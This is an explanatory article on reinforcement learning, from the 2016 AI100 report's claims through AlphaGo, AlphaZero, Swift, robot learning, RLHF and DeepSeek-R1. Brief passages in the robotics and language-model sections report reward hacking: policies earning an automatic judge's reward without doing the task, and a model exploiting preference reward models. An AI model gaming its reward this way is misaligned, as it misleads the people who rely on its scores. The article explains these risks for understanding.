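# Reinforcement learning in the 2016 AI100 report, and what became of it

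## What the 2016 report said about reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system tries actions and receives a numerical score for the results. Training then makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. Most other machine learning starts from examples that people have already gathered. Researchers had worked on reinforcement learning for decades before it drew wide public attention in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one.

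Six months later, a panel of experts convened by Stanford University listed reinforcement learning among the "hot" areas of AI research. The panel was the first of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, known as AI100, which plans a report every five years for at least a century. According to AI100, a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI had raised questions too large for a single study, so the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. A standing committee frames the questions and recruits a new Study Panel for each round. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first one, whose seventeen members came from universities, companies and research institutes. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), is mostly about how AI would affect transport, health care, work and other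 parts of life in a typical North American city. The report has one paragraph on reinforcement learning in the main text and three sentences in the overview.

### Two wordings of one claim

Traditional machine learning "has mostly focused on pattern mining", the panel wrote, whereas reinforcement learning "shifts the focus to decision making". Pattern mining here means finding regularities in a fixed set of data, such as which arrangements of pixels go with the word "cat". The result is a description or a prediction, and people decide what to do with it. A reinforcement learning system outputs an action and then has to respond to the consequences.

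In the overview, the panel described the shift more exactly, as one "from pattern recognition to experience-driven sequential decision-making". The two adjectives matter because decision-making alone does not distinguish reinforcement learning from other methods. A program that approves or refuses loans makes decisions, but it may have learned from a fixed file of old cases, and it treats each applicant separately. "Experience-driven" means that the data come from the system's own actions, and "sequential" means that each decision helps determine the situation in which the system makes the next one.

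The AI100 panel wrote that reinforcement learning had existed as a framework for several decades, but that its methods "have not found great success in practice", mainly because of "issues of representation and scaling". The panel did not explain these two terms, which refer to connected problems. Scaling is a problem because the simplest reinforcement learning programs keep a table with an entry for every situation they can meet, recording how well things tend to go from there. That works for a small maze, but a robot arm with ten joints, each measured to one of ten settings, has ten billion positions, and Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal ones. Programs can avoid needing such a table if situations are described so that a lesson learned in one carries over to others like it. Finding such a description is the problem of representation. Engineers used to choose the descriptive features by hand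 and had to start again for each new task.

One exception was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, which learned by playing against itself and in later versions came close to the best human players. The panel cites it in a footnote as an example of what neural networks can do. For a long time, few other tasks proved as easy for reinforcement learning.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, then gave the field what the panel called a "shot in the arm" by easing both of the old difficulties. A deep network can take in a fairly raw description of a situation, such as the stones on a board, and form its own features during training. Because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, it can also respond sensibly to positions it was not trained on.

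The main text and the overview differ in how strongly they state the last part of the claim, which concerns the future. The main text says reinforcement learning "will help" AI to advance into learning about and carrying out actions in the real world, while the overview says only that it "promises" to do so. The overview also credits the method with "some practical, real-world successes", but the only success that either passage names is in a board game. In the more careful entry on robotics, the panel wrote that reinforcement learning might help robots because it needs no labelled data, provided that the robots can explore without harming themselves or others.

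The panel's eleven "hot" areas were those receiving the most attention. It said they were "not necessarily more important or valuable than other ones", and it expected areas then out of fashion to come back.

In the executive summary, AI100's panel saw no reason to fear that AI would soon endanger humanity. It wrote that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that such machines were unlikely in the near future. The panel did not connect this statement to reinforcement learning, the one method on its list whose whole purpose is to train systems towards results many steps ahead. That purpose does not contradict the statement, because in 2016 the aim of such a system was a number its designers had chosen, and AlphaGo's aim ended with the game. But a reader who wanted to know where machines with longer-lasting goals might come from would have had good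 reason to look at the report's paragraph on reinforcement learning.

### The basic concepts

Suppose a small cleaning robot has to find its way back to its charger. At every moment it is in some state, which includes whatever matters for its next choice, such as its position, direction and remaining battery. It then takes an action, such as rolling forward or turning. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and gives a probability for each possible action. After the action, the robot is in a new state and receives a reward, a number computed by a rule the designers chose. Here the reward could be 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for anything else.

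Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole course of action, with later ones usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

In this formula, r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If the robot reaches its charger on the third move, its rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and with a discount of 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A route with one more move gives 0.729. Training therefore favours the shorter route, even though both end in the same reward and the robot has no explicit instruction to hurry. The discount also determines how far ahead rewards still matter. With a discount of 0.9, a reward on the fiftieth move counts for less than 1% of its full value, compared with about 61% at 0.99.

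Supervised learning, which trains on examples labeled with the right answer, could tackle the same task. Someone would steer the robot home a few thousand times, and a network would learn to predict the person's move in each state. Those recordings stay the same however badly the network does. In reinforcement learning, the robot collects data by following its own policy, so a poor policy also gathers poor data. If the policy always turns left, the robot gets plenty of experience of the left side of the room and none of the right.

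A reward also provides less information than a recording. A recording shows the correct move, while a reward of 0 doesn't show which move would have been better. When a reward of 1 arrives after a hundred moves, the training method has to spread the credit over all of them, even though some brought the robot closer and others were detours. Supervised learning doesn't have this problem because every example includes the correct answer.

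These differences concern where the data and the feedback come from. The neural network may be the same in both cases, and a policy has to recognise patterns to pick good moves. "Shifts the focus" is therefore a fair description, as long as readers don't take it to mean that reinforcement learning does without pattern recognition.

### How far AlphaGo supports the claim

AlphaGo was the AI100 panel's evidence that the long period of poor results was over. The panel wrote that the program's victory "was due in large part to reinforcement learning". It summarized the training in one sentence, writing that the developers started the program from a database of expert human play and then refined it through many games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* by Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), which the panel cites for AlphaGo, gives a more complicated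 account. It describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015, which was a predecessor of the one that played Lee Sedol.

The DeepMind team began with supervised learning. They trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server to predict the human player's move. It was right 57% of the time, compared with about 44% for the best earlier programs.

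The team then made a copy of this network and improved it by self-play, that is, by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The reward was 0 throughout the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. There was no discount, so every move in a won game had a return of +1. After each batch of games the training procedure adjusted the network's weights w according to a simple rule:

change in w ∝ z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂w

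Here p(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to move a in position s, and z is the final result, +1 or −1. The rule makes each move slightly more likely if the game was won and slightly less likely if it was lost. In the supervised stage, when the network learned to imitate human experts, the team had used the same rule, except that a was the expert's move instead of the network's own and the update was not multiplied by z.

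This is a crude way to assign credit, because a brilliant move in a lost game counts as a bad one. Such errors cancel out only over a great many games. They did here, and the self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people.

The team next trained a value network, which estimates from a position who is going to win. They first used complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game, and the two errors were almost equal, at about 0.23. In form this was supervised learning again, since every position came with its result, but the system had produced the examples itself, and they were more varied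 than the available human games could provide.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. A policy network suggested which moves to explore. At the end of each line of play, the program judged the position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout, a fast simulated game played to the finish. It passed these judgements back up the tree, then played the move it had explored most often.

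Silver and colleagues found that their search worked better when the policy network trained on human games suggested the moves, even though the self-play network beat it four times out of five. They presumed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, which a search needs, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The value network, however, performed better when it was derived from the self-play policy than from the human-trained policy.

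The panel's "in large part" still holds, but its one-sentence summary of the training is less accurate. The agent that started from human play and then refined itself was the self-play policy network, which DeepMind left out of the search. Reinforcement learning contributed to the program's play through the value network, which judged positions. That contribution was large, since the version that used both the value network and rollouts won at least 95% of its games against versions that relied on only one. Still, the program chose which moves to examine by imitating people, and it looked ahead using search, one of the oldest techniques in AI. Elsewhere in the report, the panel listed planning among the approaches that had lost favour, partly because it depends on modelling assumptions that realistic applications seldom meet. Looking ahead worked so well in Go because the rules are a perfect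 model of the game.

For the same reason, the match was weak evidence about action in the real world. A Go program needs only computing time to play millions of games, and the winner is always clear. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games but was still given the rules.

### What the later panels made of it

Michael Littman of Brown University, who researches reinforcement learning, chaired the second panel. Its report, AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), came out that September. Littman told Brown University (2021) that in five years AI had moved from research labs "to something that's out in society affecting people's lives". The panel still described AlphaGo as a triumph of AI built for a single task. The first panel would probably have agreed, since it had written that every application of AI needed "years of focused research and a careful,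 unique construction".

The 2021 panel noted that programmers usually define the reward by hand. The 2016 paragraph mentions experience, decisions and actions, but not reward. The omission is easy to understand because the paragraph's example is AlphaGo, and the rules of Go determine who has won. For a cleaning robot, someone has to choose the reward, and it may not match what the owner wants.

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, shifted the focus to scaling, or building AI systems with ever more data and computing power. A twelve-member panel under Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford published it on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists twelve takeaways from the report, the first of which is that scaling produced the chief advances in generative AI since 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream*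 (2026), an announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, the panel also reviewed the 2021 predictions and asked why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. The advances in generative AI came mostly from networks that learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. In the 2016 report's terms this is pattern mining, and it went much further than the report's contrast between pattern mining and decision making would have led anyone to expect.

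None of the twelve takeaways mentions reinforcement learning by name, but it is relevant to how the panel expects AI to progress. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel expects progress to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, because new high-quality data are running short and computing power for the largest models costs too much. Developers rely largely on reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A shortage of human text is also less of an obstacle to reinforcement learning because it produces its own experience, as AlphaGo's value network had already shown on a small scale when the human games proved too few.

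## Learning from self-play, simulation and the physical world

AlphaGo's training began with games played by humans, but DeepMind soon dropped them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

### The training loop of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. From a board position the network computes a probability p for every possible move and a number v, its estimate of the final result, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win for the player whose turn it is. The weights are random at first, so both outputs are worthless. Training improves them by repeating three steps:

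1. **Search.** In each position the program runs 1,600 simulated lines of play. Each line follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N counts how often the search has already tried the move. The bonus draws the search towards moves the network proposes and shrinks as the search explores them.
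2. **Play.** The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program draws its move from π, does the same for the other side, and continues to the end of the game. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 or −1.
3. **Training.** The program adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. The next games use the improved network.

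Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the positions it leads to look so good that the search spends 60% of its simulations there. Training then raises the network's probability for that move towards 60%. The next search starts with better probabilities, so it can explore promising lines more deeply.

The training step lowers this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network estimated +0.6 and the player lost, the squared error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. The term −π · log p is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those of the search. The last term penalises large weights θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games, and the constant c sets the strength of this penalty.

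This assigns credit much more finely than AlphaGo's rule did. Each position has its own target from the search, so a good move can get a high probability even if the player later lost. As with AlphaGo's value network, the update is supervised learning on examples the program produced itself.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which also used human data and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate expert moves. This network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Search also contributed a lot to AlphaGo Zero's strength. The full program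 was rated 5,185 and its network alone 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point gap means winning 75% of games. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, covered in the next section, is a comparable case in language.

AlphaZero applied almost the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, counting a draw as 0. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network for each game, then tested the networks in 100-game matches against leading programs.

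| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games alone. When playing chess, though, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while its opponent, Stockfish, examined 70 million.

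AlphaZero used the rules during its search to work out the position after each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. Its network takes an internal description of the situation and an imagined action, and predicts the next internal description, the reward, the promising moves and the likely result. MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. It still needed the real games for experience and scores. Even a version designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames of each Atari game, more than five weeks of play at normal speed.

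### Conditions that a robot lacks

Board games suit this kind of training unusually well. The rules of Go gave AlphaGo a perfect simulator and an exact reward, and the program can start a new game at any time. Mistakes are also harmless, which matters for a method that begins with random moves.

All of this is harder for a robot folding laundry. Nobody can predict exactly how a shirt will crumple. Someone has to judge whether it is properly folded, then mess it up again for the next attempt. A bad movement can break the robot or hurt a bystander. Experience also comes slowly. A robot arm described below made 456 attempts in six hours, and at that rate it would take 66 years to match the number of chess games AlphaZero played.

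The 2016 report touched on one of these difficulties. AI100's panel thought deep learning had barely begun to influence robotics because large sets of labelled data were so hard to collect. Its hope that reinforcement learning could help depended on what researchers call safe exploration. A common way to define this adds a second quantity to the return. Besides a reward r, each step has a cost c for harm, and the task is to

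maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

while keeping E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and d is the highest acceptable cost. For the cleaning robot, c could be 1 whenever it bumps into a person. Leaving the discount aside, d = 0.01 would then allow an average of one bump in a hundred trips. Simply subtracting a penalty from the reward is weaker, because a policy can make up for the penalty by earning enough reward elsewhere.

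The definition limits only the average cost, so it permits rare disasters, and it requires designers to know in advance which events to count. The panel's condition is also stricter than a limit on the finished policy, because it must hold for every policy the robot tries while learning, including the bad early ones. A robot that doesn't yet know what is dangerous can't calculate its expected cost. To give robots that knowledge without accidents, roboticists have mostly relied on simulation and on people.

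### Learning in simulation

A robot can crash a million times in a simulator without being damaged. But a policy trained there may come to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. One remedy is domain randomisation, which varies properties such as weight, friction and sensor noise from one attempt to the next. The policy then has to cope with a range of conditions, which designers hope will include those of the real machine.

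Another remedy is to measure the simulator's errors and correct them. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues did this with Swift, a racing drone, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Swift's perception system uses a camera and motion sensors to estimate where the drone is, and a small neural network turns that estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. The team trained only this small network by reinforcement learning. The reward was higher when the network moved the drone towards the next gate, kept the gate in view and controlled the drone smoothly. A crash subtracted 5 points and ended the attempt.

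The team trained the policy on a hundred simulated drones in parallel for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. They then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while external cameras tracked its exact position. They compared its movements and sensor readings with the simulator's predictions, built the differences into the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the updated version.

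In simulated tests with realistic sensor noise or aerodynamics, a policy trained with domain randomisation failed to finish a lap, while Swift's succeeded. Swift had the advantage of real flight data. The other methods improved when the team gave them the same data on sensor noise, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

On a real track, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had had a week to practise, and set the fastest time by half a second. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for the pilots, although its camera delivered only a quarter as many images per second as theirs. Four of its ten defeats came from hitting a gate and four from colliding with the opponent, because its policy received no information about the other drone. Swift also used a map of this particular track, had no training in recovering from a crash, and could fail if the lighting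 changed.

Swift's control policy didn't imitate human pilots, so its flying is a success for reinforcement learning. However, engineers largely built the perception system and the simulator's physics. The policy also did all its trial and error in simulation, and the 50 seconds of real flight was used to correct the simulator. Swift therefore supports the panel's forecast about acting in the real world much better than its forecast about learning there.

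Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace has since taken the approach further. Peter Stone, who chaired the 2016 panel, co-wrote the paper that introduced it, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (2026). Ace won three of five matches against elite amateurs and lost both matches against professionals (Walia, *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, 2026). According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), an improved Ace beat seven of eight professionals at least once between February and April 2026, including the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano. Five of the nine sessions had no external umpires. In the other four, Ace won all its matches against two women, half against one man and a third against another.

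Ace learned to rally through reinforcement learning in simulation, while a separate search procedure found its serves. The developers added shots from its real matches against people to the simulation, so they needed stronger and stronger opponents to produce the kinds of shots the robot would face.

### Learning from real attempts

Table tennis has clear rules, and engineers can model the ball's flight fairly well. Household work is less orderly, and developers usually start by training robots to imitate demonstrations. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Physical Intelligence trained one, called π∗0.6, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) then had it practise on real robots.

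For each task, the team first gave the model further demonstrations. Robots then attempted the task, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward was −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty for failing, so a quick success scored best. A second network learned to predict the score from any point in an attempt. The method compared this network's predictions before and after each action to determine whether the action had helped, then labelled it good or bad. The model learned to produce either kind of action, depending on the label it was given. In use, it was always given the "good" label. This let the model learn from failed attempts without copying them.

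The fairest way to measure what practice added is to compare the robot's results with those of the same model trained only on demonstrations. Practice more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and folding varied laundry. Some of the improvement came from people, who sometimes took over to correct a mistake. But in a test on T-shirts and shorts without such corrections, two rounds of 300 attempts still raised the number folded per hour by about 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which the earlier policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts without new demonstrations or corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

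π∗0.6 learned the tasks by imitation, and reinforcement learning made it faster and more reliable. Demonstrations also made exploration safer, because the robot began with reasonable movements and strayed only a little from them. People did much of what is automatic in a board game, such as judging the results and resetting the scene, and they stepped in before mistakes became serious.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to automate much of that work in *Find Something You Can't Do*. In their system, FIND, a vision-language model looks at the table and chooses a task that is possible with the objects where they are, favouring tasks the robot has recently done badly. Each task starts where the last one ended, so the robot needs few resets. The same model compares pictures from before and after the attempt and gives a reward of 1 or 0. With an automatic judge, a policy may learn to earn the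 reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking, so it matters that people independently assessed the final results.

The reported success rate on eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. During one six-hour run, a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times. FIND relies on imitation even more visibly than π∗0.6. It leaves an earlier model, π0.5, unchanged and learns only small corrections to that model's movements, with a fixed limit on their size. Fang and colleagues assume that the starting model already has some skill at each task, so reinforcement learning only has to refine its behaviour.

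Using more robots can make up for how slowly each one gathers experience. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that improve a common policy by sharing their attempts. They learn first from expert supervision and then from the fleet's own successes, with no further demonstrations. The second stage is supervised learning, although the data comes from the robots' own actions.

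Swift's control policy learned to fly without the large labelled data sets whose scarcity had concerned the 2016 panel. For household tasks, Physical Intelligence did collect a very large set of demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to improve on them. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects the field to settle on large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Developers already train language models in a similar order, first to imitate human text and then with reinforcement learning.

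## Reinforcement learning in language models: human preferences and checkable answers

Training a language model begins with pattern mining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The pretrained model continues text well, but the most likely continuation is often not what a user wants. For instance, it may follow a question with more questions, because web pages contain many lists of them. Developers then use reinforcement learning to change what the model writes. The reward comes either from a prediction of what people would prefer or from a program that checks the answer.

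### Rewards from human comparisons

The use of predicted preferences began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily turn into a formula, such as a good backflip. They showed people two clips of the system, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to score behaviour to fit these choices. The policy was trained on the scores while people kept comparing new clips.

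The reward model turns two scores into a probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Here r(A) is the total score of clip A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. This step is supervised learning, with the human choices as the labels.

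The method saves much human time because the reward model can score millions of moments that nobody has watched. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote model replies for a set of some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' replies from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, and a reward model learned from these pairs using the same formula. The team then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all.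 Leaving out one term, the training objective was to

maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

where x is the prompt, y the reply and r the reward model's score. The second part is a penalty for drifting away from the model that had only imitated the contractors. It compares the probability that the new policy π gives to the reply with the probability under the old model π₀. If a reply has become ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. The reward model has learned from replies similar to those of the old model, and its scores become less trustworthy further away, where the policy could find text that scores well but that people would dislike. The term left out above mixes in some ordinary next-token training, which limited the loss of other language skills.

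Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Some of that improvement came from training the model to imitate replies written by contractors. Contractors also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on those written replies, which is a clearer measure of the effect of reinforcement learning. The reward was still an imperfect guide. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group of people.

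### One reply and one score

RLHF fits only part of the AI100 panel's phrase "experience-driven sequential decision-making". The training is experience-driven because the policy learns from its own replies, although the scores come from a model of earlier human judgements. It is less clearly sequential. Ouyang and colleagues call their setting a "bandit environment", a term that comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. The model receives a prompt, writes one reply and gets one score, and the next prompt is unrelated.

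Writing is also sequential, since each token affects which ones make sense later. But nothing outside the model responds between tokens, so the next state is always the text so far plus the token the model has just chosen. For the simulated robots of 2017, the state after every movement also depended on gravity, so RLHF became less sequential when it moved from robots to language.

### Rewards from checkable answers

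For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so developers don't need to predict what people would prefer. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. The reward from such a check, called a verifiable reward, is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The best-known public account of this kind of training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The journal Nature published the paper that September. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a method called group relative policy optimisation. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the method compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

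A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A is the answer's advantage. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage rises to +2.65, so a rare success has more influence. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so it can't learn from problems that are far too hard. AlphaZero didn't have this difficulty, because in self-play its opponent was always at its own level.

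Training then changes the network's weights w in nearly the same way as AlphaGo's self-play did:

change in w ∝ A × ∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w

The advantage A replaces the game result, +1 or −1, and the whole answer y replaces the move. Every token in a right answer becomes more likely, including those in any detours. The full method also limits how strongly a single update can push an answer's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference model. In DeepSeek's training, the latest policy became the new reference every 400 steps, so over the whole run the model could move much further from its starting point than InstructGPT could from its fixed reference.

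Guo and colleagues first trained a model called R1-Zero in this way. They started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped the usual supervised stage because they suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could discover. They prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer, and rewarded it for answering correctly and following the required format. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days.

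On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the model's accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7%. Its answers also grew much longer. It began to check its own steps and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of this.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of supervised training. They also combined the rewards for checkable answers with reward models for helpfulness and safety, although the preferences about helpfulness came from another language model, not people. The team used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model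 to exploit them. They considered large-scale reinforcement learning unsolved for tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the result.

### Agents that act over many steps

R1-Zero still wrote one answer and received one score. Training becomes more sequential when a model can use tools. Suppose an agent has to move a customer's flight. It looks up the booking, tries to change it, gets an error message, finds that the fare doesn't allow changes and looks for another option. Each call may alter the booking system, and the agent gets the result only after making the call. It has access only to what the tools return, not to all of the system's records.

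*AgentGym-RL* (2025) formalizes such tasks as a series of turns, each with an action and an observation, followed by a reward between 0 and 1 for the outcome. In *ProgAgent* (2026), a program checks the final result and gives only a pass or a fail. It is then as hard to tell which actions deserve credit as it was in AlphaGo's self-play, and a pass may also reward mistakes that the agent later repaired. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that many attempts to train agents over several steps have struggled with scale and stability in complex environments.

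The training can nevertheless improve the behaviour that long tasks need. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares 100 attempts by an agent after supervised training with 100 after additional reinforcement learning. Generic commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of the agent's tool calls as it used the specialised tool for each job more often. In another test, it recovered from failed commands and checked its own changes more often. But recovering from errors remained its weakest skill, so reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to teach it.

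Developers of the leading models now present reinforcement learning as a central part of training. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The card's short training section gives no amounts of data or computing power, so outsiders can't tell how much each stage contributed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for an older model, lists both reinforcement learning data and human-preference data.

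Developers of open models give more detail. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion parameters. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train separate experts in areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, then merged the experts' weights into one model and refined it with supervised training.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero's results don't show whether reinforcement learning taught the model to reason or made it use an ability it already had. Guo and colleagues thought pretraining had contributed a lot. DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

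Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If the model succeeds on far more attempts after training, it has become more reliable at something it could already do.

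The team compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. A likely reason is that making some answers more likely makes others less likely, including unusual ones that would have solved other problems.

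Lucky guesses could distort such a test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On AIME, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for five of six such problems. Results were similar for programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. The measure could also detect new abilities. A model trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

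These results are good evidence about the training methods of early 2025, but Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training or interaction with tools would change them. Later in 2025, the ProRL project argued that longer training does expand what a model can solve. A controlled experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) supports this. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers improved it faster at first, but the gains levelled off, while reinforcement learning was slower and still producing gains at the end. The trained model could reliably solve hard new problems within 16 attempts, although complete solutions were practically out of the base model's reach even with 1,024 attempts. This difference might not have appeared in a short training run.

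The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the training that comes before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model improved its results on school mathematics problems, whether it was given one attempt or 32. When supervised training came first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more consistent. This difference doesn't fully explain the findings of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models had also gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal a crossover that sometimes appeared only after hundreds.

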